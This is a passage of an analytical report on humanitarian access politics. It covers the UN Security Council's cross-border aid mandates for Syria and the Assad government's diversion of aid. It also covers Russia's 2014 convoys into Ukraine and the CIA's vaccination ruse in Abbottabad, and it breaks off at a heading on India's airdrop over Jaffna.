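The Council renewed the mandate five times without removing a crossing, although Russia and others began to abstain in 2017. From 2020 it allowed fewer crossings.

| Date | Resolution | Named crossings | Duration | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 2165 | Bab al-Hawa, Bab al-Salam, Al Yarubiyah, Al-Ramtha | 180 days | 15–0–0 |
| December 2014 | 2191 | The same four | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
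| December 2015 | 2258 | The same four | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2016 | 2332 | The same four | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2017 | 2393 | The same four | 12 months | 12–0–3 |
| December 2018 | 2449 | The same four | 12 months | 13–0–2 |
| January 2020 | 2504 | Bab al-Hawa, Bab al-Salam | 6 months | 11–0–4 |
| July 2020 | 2533 | Bab al-Hawa | 12 months | 12–0–3 |
| July 2021 | 2585 | Bab al-Hawa | 12 months (Russia read it as 6, extendable by 6) | 15–0–0 |
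| July 2022 | 2642 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 12–0–3 |
| January 2023 | 2672 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 15–0–0 |
| July 2023 | Draft by Brazil and Switzerland | Bab al-Hawa | 9 months | 13–1–1 (Russian veto) |
| July 2023 | Draft by Russia | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 2–3–10 (failed) |

The Council needed five votes in six days to renew the authorization in July 2020. Russia and China vetoed two drafts, and two Russian drafts failed for lack of support, according to the *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work. The resolution that passed dropped the Bab al-Salam crossing. The United Nations (2020) reported that aid for northern Aleppo then had to go through Bab al-Hawa, travel further on bad roads and cross between areas held by different forces.

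Losing crossings did not reduce the total number of trucks. About 525 trucks a month crossed until April 2020, and nearly 600 a month from then until July 2023, though the 2023 earthquake response raised the later figure. The cuts in crossings harmed particular places, above all the north-east.

### The case for sovereignty and cross-line aid

Russia and China argued that the mandate was an extraordinary measure that infringed Syria's sovereignty and should end as soon as possible. They wanted aid to travel cross-line instead, from government territory. China's ambassador called the mechanism a temporary arrangement. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said in July 2023 that it looked "completely anachronistic". He accused armed groups in Idlib of blocking cross-line convoys. He also accused Western donors of paying for recovery projects only outside government areas and of suffocating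 the rest of Syria with sanctions.

Part of this case is sound. The government had regained much of the country since 2014, and an exception to the rule of consent should end when the reason for it ends. The UN had not used Al-Ramtha since the summer of 2018, when government forces retook the Syrian side, so the Council lost little by dropping it. The armed groups in Idlib also had to agree to any convoy from government territory. In April 2020, after nearly four weeks, the Syrian government approved a request for a joint UN and Red Cross visit to Idlib, but the pandemic put the visit on hold.

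The case depends, however, on whether cross-line aid could replace cross-border aid, and the closure of Al Yarubiyah in January 2020 tested this. The UN had sent only 109 trucks through the crossing, but they carried medical supplies it could not get to the north-east any other way. To send medicines from Damascus instead, an agency had to apply to the foreign ministry, get a letter from the health ministry for each convoy, and then get further approvals from the health ministry and the security services before loading.

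By May, three UN agencies had delivered five medical consignments, three by air and two by road. These deliveries reached 6 of the 12 hospitals that had depended on Al Yarubiyah, 24 of the 58 health centres and 3 of the 37 mobile clinics. Some clinics were about to run out of insulin and anaesthetics. The pandemic made supplies harder to get that spring, but cross-line coverage of these facilities had been about as low in 2019. The UN had not yet made any cross-line deliveries in the north-west.

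In 2023, Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, also argued that the UN mandate gave Bab al-Hawa "gold standard" monitoring, and that without it control would pass to the Syrian government. That government had a record of steering the aid it permitted, so donors had little reason to trust it with more.

### The earthquake of February 2023

On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria and killed more than 50,000 people. More than 4,500 of them died in north-west Syria, where about 855,000 people had their homes damaged or destroyed, according to *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* (Lederer, 2023). The Council's mandate allowed the UN to use only one border crossing, Bab al-Hawa, and UN trucks did not start crossing again until 9 February.

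On 13 February President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to open two more crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, for three months, and later extended this to 13 August. Opposition forces held the Syrian side of Bab al-Salam, so Assad's permission removed no physical obstacle there, but the UN would not use the crossing without either his consent or a Council decision.

From 9 to 16 February, 143 trucks crossed, or about 18 a day, according to Daily Sabah (2023). In April 2020, inspectors handled more than 70 a day. Much of the difference was probably due to damage on the Turkish side, where the UN had its warehouses and yards, and some to the week-long wait for a second crossing. By 20 February all three crossings were working and the total had reached 227 trucks, according to Global Issues' *Syria-Türkiye* (2023).

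The government's permission let more aid into Syria, but it also gave opponents of the mandate an example of cross-border aid that did not need the Security Council's authorization.

### The veto and Assad's offer

The mandate was due to expire on 10 July 2023. Brazil and Switzerland, which drafted the Council's texts on aid to Syria, first proposed extending it by twelve months. Russia wanted six. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* describes a late attempt by the United Arab Emirates to reach a compromise using wording from Russia and Syria, which would have extended the mandate by six months, then by three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. Brazil and Switzerland left this out because they thought most members would reject it, and proposed nine months instead.

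On 11 July thirteen members voted for the nine-month draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. It was Russia's fifth veto on cross-border aid to Syria since 2019. Russia had kept negotiating after earlier vetoes, but this time its ambassador, Nebenzya, said that if Russia's own draft failed, the mechanism "can as well shut down". Only Russia and China voted for that draft. The American ambassador objected that the Russian draft would expire in the middle of winter and accused Russia of bullying the Council.

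Two days later, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, the same length as the renewal that Western governments had just voted down. Syria's ambassador called it a "sovereign decision", Al-Monitor (2023) reported. Syria required that the UN not communicate with "terrorist organizations" or the bodies that administered the north-west for them, and that the ICRC and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise distribution.

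OCHA replied that Syria's permission could be a lawful basis for the operation, but that both conditions were unacceptable. The UN could not move aid safely without talking to whoever controlled the roads. Supervision by the other two organisations would compromise the UN's independence, and neither of them was present in the north-west.

In hindsight, the Western governments might have done better to accept the six-month extension Russia proposed. It would have kept the Monitoring Mechanism and the right to cross without Syria's agreement, at least until January. They could reasonably have feared that each concession would lead to another, as the shrinking list of crossings suggests, but they ended up with six months anyway and lost both the mechanism and the right.

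### Deliveries after the lapse

Bab al-Hawa had carried about 85 percent of the UN's truck deliveries to the north-west. On the last day of the mandate, 79 trucks crossed there and 20 at Bab al-Salam. Over the following weeks only 21 crossed, all at Bab al-Salam, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023). The last day was unusually busy, so comparing it with those weeks exaggerates the fall. UN agencies had already stored food, medicines and tents inside Syria, according to OCHA's *North-West Syria* (2023), and they drew on these stocks while the UN negotiated.

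Global Issues' *Syria-Türkiye* (2023) reported that in August the UN announced an agreement with the Syrian government to reopen Bab al-Hawa for six months. From then on, the UN's use of the crossing depended on the Syrian government's consent, even though that government did not control the crossing.

In 2024, 807 trucks crossed under this arrangement, or fewer than 70 a month, compared with nearly 600 a month in the last three years of the mandate. The veto was only part of the reason. WFP, which had sent most of the trucks, ended its general food assistance across Syria in January 2024 because it had run short of money. The two causes may be connected, since some donors had warned that losing the mandate would make it harder for them to fund projects in the north-west, but nobody has separated their effects.

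### Whether the UN had needed the Council at all

International lawyers said in a letter to *The Guardian* in April 2014 that the UN could cross into opposition areas without Syria's consent. If they were right, the UN had no legal reason to stop using Bab al-Hawa in July 2023. People in Idlib needed as much help on 11 July as they had the day before, and the same forces controlled the road.

The UN did not accept this view. OCHA's reply to Syria treated the government's permission as a lawful basis for crossing, which would have been unnecessary if the UN had needed no permission. In resolution 2165, the Council condemned Syria's "arbitrary and unjustified withholding of consent", which also suggests that consent was needed. But this is an inference from the preamble, and several of the governments that voted for the resolution may have cared more about getting trucks across the border than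 about settling a dispute over treaties.

Even if the authorization was legally unnecessary, it had practical value. According to ELAC, it reassured neighbouring states and donors, and it let the UN openly coordinate with NGOs that had been crossing without consent. Turkey and Jordan would probably not have let tens of thousands of UN trucks cross their borders on the basis of a legal argument alone.

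Council authorization made aid for millions of people depend on a vote that Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, could veto. ELAC also warns that the attention to consent in Syria could give governments elsewhere a say over each movement of an operation they have already approved. It asks whether quieter negotiations outside the Council might have achieved more. That seems doubtful for Syria, where the government had refused to comply with a unanimous demand, but it is a fair warning to agencies that turn to the Council before trying to negotiate.

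### Since the fall of Assad

Opposition forces overthrew Assad in December 2024. The Turkish route stayed open with the consent of the new authorities. In 2025, 3,465 trucks, over four times as many as the year before, brought in more than 79,000 tonnes of supplies by this route. The supplies helped about 399,000 people a month across the country.

The UN ended the operation on 31 December 2025. Its spokesman announced this the following May, saying that the crossings had reopened to commercial traffic and that aid could now use ordinary supply routes, according to *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* (UN News, 2026). Since July 2023, 6,124 trucks had crossed with the government's consent, about a tenth of the number that had crossed under the mandate.

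Humanitarian access inside Syria can still be a problem. After violence in the southern region of Suweida in July 2025, the Council called for unhindered access there, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Syria*. It did so in a non-binding statement, the same instrument it had tried first in October 2013.

By 2022, no other conflict had received a mandate like Syria's, and ELAC thought another was extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. That prediction has held so far in Sudan. In late 2026, UN trucks still use the Adré crossing with the government's permission, although the RSF holds most of the land behind it, much as Syria's opposition held the land behind Bab al-Hawa.

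## How Damascus controlled the aid it permitted

While the Security Council argued over cross-border aid, UN agencies and NGOs were running a larger operation from Damascus with the Syrian government's consent. The government decided separately on each visa, partner, project, field visit and convoy, which gave it repeated chances to steer the aid. Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the System* (2019) describes how this worked, drawing on 33 interviews with aid workers, experts, former officials and people in affected communities.

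### Permission at every step

International organisations had to register in Damascus. In March 2019 the government listed organisations that it would not register because of their politics. Once registered, an organisation needed visas for its foreign staff, and the foreign ministry could revoke them. One organisation planned a legal aid project that the social affairs ministry had approved. The foreign ministry objected to the project at a meeting and revoked the visas of the organisation's international staff the next day, which ended the project.

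Aid organisations also had to work through a government ministry or a local partner that Syrian intelligence had vetted. Of the 13 humanitarian organisations that Human Rights Watch spoke to, 12 worked with the Syrian Arab Red Crescent or the Syria Trust for Development, which President Assad's wife had founded. Local staff said that intelligence officers could demand the lists of aid recipients at any time, so a family hiding from them might reveal its address by registering for food. The Red Crescent replied that it worked only on the basis of need and had dismissed staff and volunteers in a few cases of misconduct.

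Agencies next needed approval for the project itself. An agency might offer to repair schools in one district, and officials would suggest a different district until the agency gave in. Agencies found it hard to argue because the government prevented full assessments of need and the local partner was often the only body that could survey an area. In October 2018 the UN counted 629 people in need in Harasta and 94,000 in Douma, two towns near Damascus that the government had retaken that year. An aid monitor said that Douma had nevertheless received only a fraction of the rebuilding support that went to Harasta, where many residents had returned from pro-government areas. Human Rights Watch could not check this against public data, which did not record locations in enough detail.

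Staff needed further permission to visit a project once it was running. Four aid workers said the government refused or ignored more than half of their requests, while the UN Development Programme (UNDP) reported that the approval rate for its requests had risen to 70 percent in 2018. Without visits, fraud was easy to hide. One UN agency paid a group linked to a pro-government militia for about six months before a field officer reached the site and found it empty. The group had been forging the signatures of people it claimed to have helped.

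Interviews like these can explain how the system worked but not how often each abuse happened, and UN agencies disputed some of the accounts. A leaked dataset from the social affairs ministry is firmer evidence. According to *UN Humanitarian Operations in Syria 2021-2022*, by Shaar, Alkamcha and colleagues, it lists UN partnerships with Syrian NGOs from about June 2020 to April 2022 and whether the government let each one start, let it continue or made it stop.

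### Medicines taken off convoys

The government controlled convoys to opposition-held areas most tightly. According to SJAC, a group that collects evidence of abuses in Syria, the government ordered aid agencies in 2018 to remove 70 percent of the medical supplies from a large convoy before it could go to Eastern Ghouta, which includes Douma and Harasta. SJAC also obtained memos in which intelligence agencies told their branches to work with the Red Crescent and "select the types of aid that will be allowed" in opposition areas.

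Human Rights Watch (2019) concluded from such documents that removing life-saving supplies was government policy, so the government could not excuse it by saying that soldiers at a checkpoint had exceeded their orders. Fearing that doctors would treat wounded fighters would not have made the removals lawful either. The documents also record arrests of people who came to distribution centres for aid. They do not record the total amount of supplies that convoys lost.

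### An aid dollar at the official rate

Aid agencies needed Syrian pounds to pay local suppliers and staff, and the government made them buy those pounds at an official exchange rate. Suppose a dollar is worth 2,000 pounds on the open market but only 1,000 at the official rate. If local prices follow the market rate, an agency that changes a dollar at the official rate can buy only 50 cents' worth of blankets, and the other 50 cents goes to someone else.

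Private banks had to sell half of their foreign currency to Syria's central bank. If the central bank also paid the official rate, it paid 500 pounds, worth 25 cents at the market rate, for half of the agency's dollar, and so gained 25 cents. The private bank could sell the other half, which had also cost it 500 pounds, to an importer at a rate that the central bank set, provided that officials approved the import. The remaining 25 cents of the gain therefore went to the bank or the importer, and officials helped decide which importers benefited. When an agency's dollars went straight to the central bank, the state could keep the full 50 cents.

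*How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, tried to measure the loss. It examined all 779 entries for Syria in the UN's procurement data for 2019 and 2020 and used the contractors' locations to identify contracts that the UN had probably paid in pounds. It found at least $113 million of such contracts in 2020 and estimated that $60 million of this was lost in the exchange, bringing the loss over both years to $100 million. The gap between the official and market rates later widened. In March 2021 the official rate was 1,500 pounds to the dollar and the market rate was 4,700, so an agency lost 68 cents of every dollar it changed.

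These figures leave out NGOs, staff salaries, cash handouts to families, and suppliers whose names the UN withheld. One of the researchers, Karam Shaar, later estimated that the UN had exchanged about $340 million in 2020 and lost $170 million of that, according to OCCRP's *Millions in UN Funding Flow to War Profiteers and Human Rights Abusers* (2022). The UN did not publish how much it exchanged, and OCHA and five other UN bodies did not reply when the CSIS researchers asked.

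The estimates could also be too high, because they count the whole gap between the two rates as a loss. That is correct only if local prices had risen fully in line with the market rate. Wages and state-controlled prices often lag behind a falling currency, and if they did, an agency's pounds would have bought somewhat more than the estimates imply. The loss was also not all government revenue, since banks and importers could take a share.

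### Who sold to the UN

Agencies also bought food, fuel, hotel rooms and security from Syrian companies. Two Syrian research groups audited the hundred largest private suppliers for 2019 and 2020, and Shaar and colleagues did the same for 2021 and 2022. They traced each company's owners through business directories, news reports and social media, and gave the company one of four risk ratings for links to human rights abuses.

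| | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| UN purchases from suppliers in Syria | $398 million | $309 million |
| Share from suppliers the UN did not name | 18% | 16% |
| Purchases from the 100 largest named private suppliers | $294 million | $230 million |
| Share of these from "high risk" or "very high risk" firms | 47% | 52% |
| Share of these from firms with owners under sanctions | 23% | 31% |

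The riskier firms' share of purchases rose, but the amount they received dropped from about $137 million to $120 million because total purchases fell.

The figures for sanctions depend heavily on one company. The Syrian Olive Oil Company sold WFP almost $34 million of goods in 2021–22, nearly half of all purchases from firms with owners under sanctions. The European Union sanctioned its largest named shareholder in 2011 but removed him from the list in 2023 for lack of proof that he was associated with the government. Without this company, the share for 2021–22 would be about 17 percent instead of 31. The earlier figure might also fall if it includes sales by the company.

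A high rating is a warning and does not prove wrongdoing. The method rates every private security firm "very high risk", and a company can be "high risk" because an owner sits in parliament. The audits also measured the value of contracts, which is much larger than the profit, since most of a food contract pays for food. They did not test whether the UN paid too much for the food or whether it reached hungry people. Donors were giving Syria around $2.5 billion a year, so purchases from the riskier firms in 2019–20 came to about 3 percent of the aid.

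Human Rights Watch (2022) found that the UN's checks on suppliers relied on information from the suppliers or on UN sanctions lists, which covered al-Qaeda, its affiliates and Islamic State but nobody in the Syrian government. A company under American or European sanctions could therefore pass. The best-known example was the Four Seasons hotel in Damascus, where many foreign UN staff lived. Its main owner was under American and European sanctions, and AP reported that the UN had spent an estimated $70 million there between 2014 and 2022.

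### The inquiry into the WHO office

Staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Damascus accused the head of their office, Akjemal Magtymova, of favouring the government. Cheng (2022) reported the accusations in *WHO Syria boss accused of corruption, fraud, abuse, AP finds*, drawing on more than 100 confidential documents and messages. At least a dozen staff had complained, and WHO at times had more than 20 investigators on the case. Magtymova called the accusations defamatory and said her obligations to WHO prevented her from answering questions.

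At least five staff members said she had used WHO money to buy computers, gold coins and cars for the health ministry and others. AP could not corroborate this. Staff also said they had been pressured to buy fuel and other basic supplies from senior members of the government at inflated prices, and that she had hired officials' relatives.

AP had better evidence of poor accounting. During a spot check on a health project in northern Syria, staff found that the quantities of medicine did not match the invoices, wheelchairs and hearing devices were missing, and most of the rented storage building was empty. Magtymova's superior had complained that the office's spending reports were long overdue. The office had a budget of about $115 million in 2021, but the documents do not show how much of that the government or its allies took.

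WHO had appointed an acting representative by May 2022 and informed its donors, according to The National (2022). WHO told AP that its investigation reports are not normally public, so outsiders cannot easily find out which complaints it upheld.

### What Assad's files revealed

After Assad fell in December 2024, journalists obtained internal records from his intelligence services and from some of the UN's contractors. The most revealing records concern Shorouk, a security firm that guarded UN offices. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reported that the UN had paid Shorouk at least $11 million between 2014 and 2024. In 2019 Shorouk's manager sent the General Intelligence Directorate, a service notorious for torture, a cheque for 50 million Syrian pounds (about $100,000) as the directorate's "profit share". In 2021 he wrote that the directorate owned and controlled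 the company. He now denies this and says he was paying protection money.

Earlier researchers had linked Shorouk to Assad's brother Maher. They were right to suspect the firm but may have misidentified its owner, because outsiders could learn little from public sources.

The foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, explained in a memo why the government wanted Syrian firms to keep the UN's security contracts. Their guards could watch for "suspicious activities" by UN employees, and the treasury profited when the UN's dollars for the guards' wages were changed at the official rate. The memo does not include a total for this profit. The UN told ICIJ that it had found no incident in which the guards spied on its staff.

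The UN also said it had no real alternative. When the UN invited bids for security work in 2022, the government revoked the licences of several other firms, leaving Shorouk and one competitor that also reportedly had government links. Intelligence officers had meanwhile discussed refusing visas to employees of any foreign security company. The government could thus ensure that its own firm won without breaking the UN's procurement rules.

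Since Assad's fall, the number of WFP's suppliers in Syria has grown from about 40 to more than 300, according to ICIJ's *Companies once tied to Assad kept winning UN contracts* (2026). This supports the UN's claim that it had little choice before, although the easing of sanctions also brought in new companies. At least 11 firms with reported links to the old government, including Shorouk, still received about $10 million from the UN in 2025.

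### Why the agencies stayed

About two-thirds of Syria's people lived in areas that the government held, and no cross-border convoy could reach most of them. WFP (2024) reports that its operation in Syria helped six million people in 2022. If the government had expelled the agencies, officials and their allies would have lost the share they took, but those people would also have lost the aid that did reach them. Even if half of every dollar spent locally was lost to the exchange rate, the other half still bought aid, and the exchange rate did not affect the food that agencies imported.

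This is a strong argument for staying in Syria, and Human Rights Watch partly accepted it, supporting aid to government areas but wanting agencies to end projects whose likely harm outweighed their benefits. It is a weaker argument for accepting the government's terms. Aid was one of the main sources of revenue for the Syrian economy, so the government would have lost little by expelling one troublesome agency but a great deal by expelling them all. It gained by dealing with agencies one at a time, so Human Rights Watch proposed that donors agree on common standards and fund only the organisations that kept to them.

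Bargaining sometimes worked. After the UN reportedly negotiated a better exchange rate in 2021, the gap between the UN's rate and the market rate fell to 32 percent by September. Donor pressure narrowed it again from September 2023. Agencies also cut their purchases inside Syria by more than a fifth between the two audits, which suggests they could have bought more abroad earlier, although transport would have raised the cost.

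### The same test in the northwest

Aid that crossed from Turkey into the northwest also passed through territory whose rulers wanted a share of it. Armed groups could influence whom an NGO hired locally and whom it listed as recipients, much as intelligence officers could in government areas. In November 2024, American prosecutors announced charges against the head of an NGO's Syria office, whom they accused of diverting more than $9 million in American-funded aid to armed groups. Among other methods, the accused allegedly sent food kits to commanders and falsified records of who had received them. The charges concern one organisation, but border checks cannot catch this kind of fraud.

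The armed groups lacked the Syrian government's two most profitable methods. They had no central bank to force the UN to change money at half its value. Local companies also had less to sell to the UN, because most supplies arrived by truck. Nor could the armed groups threaten the UN's work in the rest of the country by refusing visas.

Monitoring was probably better in the northwest as well, because the UN inspected aid at the border and its contractors made checks inside Syria. The Syria Campaign (2022), an advocacy group, called the cross-border operation one of the most heavily scrutinised in the world. But the group was campaigning for changes to the UN's work in Damascus, and the contractors worked under the armed groups' control.

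Shaar and colleagues say that diversion also happened outside government areas "to a lesser extent", but they studied only government areas, where the data were better. The evidence for the comparison is therefore uneven. Researchers could trace Damascus's gains through the UN's purchases in government areas, and they got access to the government's files when it fell. The armed group that dominated Idlib led the offensive that overthrew Assad and now governs Syria, so its records are much less likely to leak.

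## Relief used as a pretext

Syria's government used the aid it permitted for its own ends, and foreign states that send aid can do the same. Governments that refuse relief often say they fear weapons in the trucks or spies among the staff. This is sometimes an excuse, but Russia, the United States and India have each given governments reason to take the fear seriously.

### Russia's first convoy to Luhansk

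By August 2014 Ukraine's army had retaken much of the country's east from Russian-backed separatists. The separatists still held the city of Luhansk, which had been without running water and power for more than two weeks. On 12 August about 270 trucks carrying almost 2,000 tons of supplies left the Moscow region for the border, according to TASS's *Deliberate delays in humanitarian aid delivery to south-east Ukraine intolerable*. Luhn and Harding (2014) reported in *The Guardian* that these were military trucks that soldiers had hastily repainted white.

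Ukraine's prime minister said his country would accept aid only from the Red Cross. ECFR's *Russia's convoy to East Ukraine* explains that the ICRC needed security guarantees from every side, including the separatists, and wanted to deliver the aid according to need and without an armed escort. The ICRC also asked for a detailed inventory, according to The Moscow Times. Ukraine suggested moving the goods onto Ukrainian trucks, but Russia's foreign minister refused, according to *Russian Aid Convoy Set to Enter Ukraine*. The two governments eventually agreed that Russian and Ukrainian customs officers would examine and seal each truck, and that a Red Cross official would travel with it.

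While the aid convoy waited in Russia, two British journalists watched about 23 Russian armoured personnel carriers drive into Ukraine at night through a gap in the border fence, according to RFE/RL's *Reports* (2014). The carriers were separate from the convoy. Russia denied that its forces had crossed.

Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belonged, were watching the border post. On 21 August customs officers from both countries checked 37 vehicles under Red Cross supervision. The next day Russia sent the whole convoy of 227 vehicles across, according to the OSCE's *Spot report UPDATE* (2014). Neither Ukraine nor the International Committee of the Red Cross had inspected the other 190. At the first day's pace, inspecting them would have taken about five more days.

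The ICRC lacked security guarantees, so it did not accompany the Russian convoy into Ukraine. Its spokeswoman said it was "not part of the convoy in any way", according to DW's *Kyiv accuses Russia of 'invasion'* (2014). Separatist forces escorted the trucks to Luhansk, according to Security Council Report's *Council Consultations on Russian Humanitarian Convoy Entering Ukraine* (2014). Ukraine's security chief called the crossing a "direct invasion" but said his country would not attack the convoy.

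Global Voices (2014) reported that journalists had looked into some of the trucks in Russia and seen buckwheat, baby food, sleeping bags, generators and water. Many trucks were less than half full. A Russian official said full trucks would have been too heavy. This is plausible for water and grain, but the drivers doubted it. The declared weights are harder to explain. VoxUkraine's *Those Trucks Putin Sent To Ukraine With ‘Humanitarian Supplies’ Were Mostly Empty* describes a truck whose papers listed eight tons of buckwheat flour, two tons above its maximum load. If every truck had the same six-ton limit, 270 trucks could have carried about 1,600 tons, not almost 2,000.

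All the vehicles were back in Russia by the afternoon of 23 August. An AP reporter looked inside about 40 of the returning trucks and found them empty, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Humanitarian Aid Convoy Returns From War-Torn East Ukraine* (2014). That counts against the theory that Russia wanted the half-empty trucks to bring fighters and arms home. But it was unclear what the convoy had delivered, because it had arrived late on Friday and the crews had only hours to unload it in a war zone.

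Outsiders found no weapons in the trucks they saw. Before the crossing, Trenin (2014), then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, argued in *The Russian Convoy* that Russia had less conspicuous ways to arm the separatists. He thought President Putin wanted to draw attention to civilian suffering and present Russia as the only country that cared about it. ECFR agrees that hidden weapons were unlikely, but adds that the publicity was useful cover for smuggling by other routes. The armoured column fits this explanation, since most of the press was watching the white trucks. The convoy could therefore have served a military purpose even if it carried only food.

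### Moscow's account

Russia said it had Ukraine's consent for the convoy. In *Statement by Mr. Andrey Kelin, Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Kelin (2014) told the OSCE that Ukraine's foreign ministry had confirmed its agreement in writing on 12 August. He said that 58 Ukrainian officials were present when the convoy crossed the border, that anyone could see the trucks held only relief goods, and that 35 centres had distributed the goods with the ICRC's help.

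Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, blamed Ukraine for the way the convoy crossed. He said that Ukrainian border guards kept claiming to have no orders to let it in, and that some of the children's food was perishable, according to UNifeed's *UN / UKRAINE 1* (2014). Part of this complaint is fair, because a government that has accepted relief must let it through quickly. President Poroshenko had agreed to a convoy in principle, and, according to Kyiv Post's *World Bulletin* (2014), the ICRC itself said on 21 August that Ukraine had delayed the aid.

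But Russia did not send the convoy Ukraine had agreed to, which Ukrainian officers would inspect and the Red Cross would accompany. Ukraine told the Security Council that Russian forces had kept its officials away from the remaining trucks (Pavlichenko (2014), in *Letter dated 22 August 2014 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*). The observers' account is closer to Ukraine's version than to Kelin's. They saw no Ukrainian officers at the crossing that morning, only some in a camp beside it who were filming the trucks as they left (OSCE (2014)). The observers did not see who had kept the officers out.

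Churkin also cited the Security Council's resolution on Syria, which Russia had voted for less than six weeks earlier. He said he was making no direct link, but "there is a precedent", according to The Interpreter's *Ukraine Liveblog Day 186* (2014), a blog strongly critical of Russia. As the blog points out, the resolution authorized UN agencies and their partners, not a state involved in the war. Russia would also have needed no precedent for acting without consent if, as Churkin claimed again the same day, it had Ukraine's official consent (ITAR-TASS's *UN SC discussion on Ukraine looked like Kingdom of Curved Mirrors* (2014)).

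When a journalist asked Churkin whether the convoy was resupplying the rebels, he replied, "With baby food." She answered that rebels have babies too. Impartial relief can feed rebels' children, but Russia could not act impartially because it already supported the rebels when it sent supplies in August. Global Rights Compliance's *ECtHR Issues its Judgment in the Inter-State Case* reports that the European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had effective control over parts of eastern Ukraine from 11 May 2014, through its own military presence and its support for armed groups there.

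### Seven years of convoys

Russia notified Ukraine of a second convoy and said it hoped for cooperation. When the trucks crossed on the night of 12 September, Russian officers quickly checked 36 vehicles and let another 180 through unchecked. Neither Ukraine nor the ICRC inspected any of them, according to OSCE (2014).

Later convoys were smaller, and the checks remained weak. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported that at the 66th convoy, by the observers' count, Ukrainian officials could look at the opened trucks only from outside, with three armed men beside them throughout. The 100th had three cargo trucks and an escort car, by the OSCE's count. *Russia Kills OSCE’s Observer Mission on Russia-Ukraine Border* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2021) notes that the border observers had no authority to search cargo. UNIAN also reported that a separate team of OSCE monitors followed one convoy to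 a compound in Luhansk but could not get in. The border mission closed when its mandate expired in September 2021.

The evidence that these convoys carried arms is suggestive at best. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, describes footage of men unloading long crates and concludes that they held weapons. It also reports that the head of the Russian Red Cross's Moscow office said the convoys were probably supplying arms, but he later denied saying so. The lack of proof does little to clear Russia, which could have settled the question by letting the ICRC or Ukrainian customs open the crates.

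People in the separatist areas did need help. In December 2014 Crisis Group (2014), which researches armed conflicts, warned of a humanitarian crisis there and thought the separatists would struggle to survive the winter without major Russian aid. Ukraine's side made the shortages worse. Pro-government militias intercepted aid convoys early in the war, and an economic blockade that began in 2017 formally exempted relief but kept much of it out, according to Crisis Group. Ukraine had good reason to distrust Russian trucks, but this did not justify stopping aid from others.

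### The vaccination ruse in Abbottabad

While Russia sent its trucks into Ukraine in full view of the press, the CIA hid an intelligence operation inside health work of a kind that Pakistan already allowed. In early 2011 the agency suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in the town of Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town, hoping his staff could get DNA from children in the compound that would show they were bin Laden's.

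The vaccine was real, but the team did not distribute it according to medical need. Protection normally takes three doses, and according to press reports that July, the team gave people in a poor district one dose each and then moved on to the suburb where bin Laden lived. The team apparently never got the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and Pakistanis learned of the ruse from the press two months later.

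After the heads of American public health schools protested to President Obama, his counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied in May 2014 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes or their workers in its operations, or exploit genetic material obtained through them. The pledge covers only one agency and one kind of health work, and leaves out food aid, clinics and surveys. Outsiders also cannot check it, so a Pakistani parent deciding whether to open the door to a vaccinator had little reason to rely on it, even if the CIA has kept it.

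### What the ruse did to vaccination

Pakistan's Taliban, who had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s, used the news in their propaganda. In *In Vaccines We Trust*, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) tried to measure the effect by using a national household survey to compare children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They expected parents in districts with more support to be more likely to believe the Taliban.

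This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before July 2011, 70 percent of infants got a vaccine both in districts where Islamist parties were strong and in districts where they were weak, and that the rate later fell to 50 percent in the first group and 65 percent in the second. The estimated effect of the disclosure and the propaganda that followed is the difference between the 20-point fall and the 5-point fall, or 15 points. Older distrust does not distort this estimate if it was stable, because it lowered the rate both before and after July 2011.

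Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell 23 to 39 percent in districts with more support for Islamist parties, relative to districts with less. Their earlier working paper reported a fall of 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation in Islamist support (a measure of how much districts typically differed). These effects are large, but because they are differences between districts, they leave out any loss of trust in vaccines that parents everywhere shared. The estimates also cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's use of it. The researchers argue in a summary published by the Cato Institute that the ruse made the Taliban's older claims more credible, and by this account neither would have done as much damage alone.

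Violence against vaccinators is a separate harm. In June 2012 a militant commander in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination until American drone strikes stopped, and that December gunmen killed several polio workers in Karachi and the north-west. The CIA's ruse gave militants an excuse to call vaccinators spies, but they had other motives too, so a count of these deaths would not show how many it caused. Attacks can also lower vaccination rates by keeping vaccinators at home, even if parents are no less willing to have their children vaccinated.

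Vaccination declined more among girls than among boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021). If a lack of visits from vaccinators were the main cause, boys and girls should have missed out about equally. The difference suggests that parents' decisions mattered, but it does not prove that parents had come to distrust vaccines. Parents who had to travel to a distant clinic because no vaccinator came might have taken only their sons.

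According to Motherboard, *New Scientist* warned that using health workers as spies could set back global public health by decades. The study covers only one country and the years soon after the disclosure, so it does not support a claim that broad. But the harm fell on children with no connection to bin Laden, and any government that distrusts foreign health workers can now cite a real example.

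### India's airdrop over Jaffna

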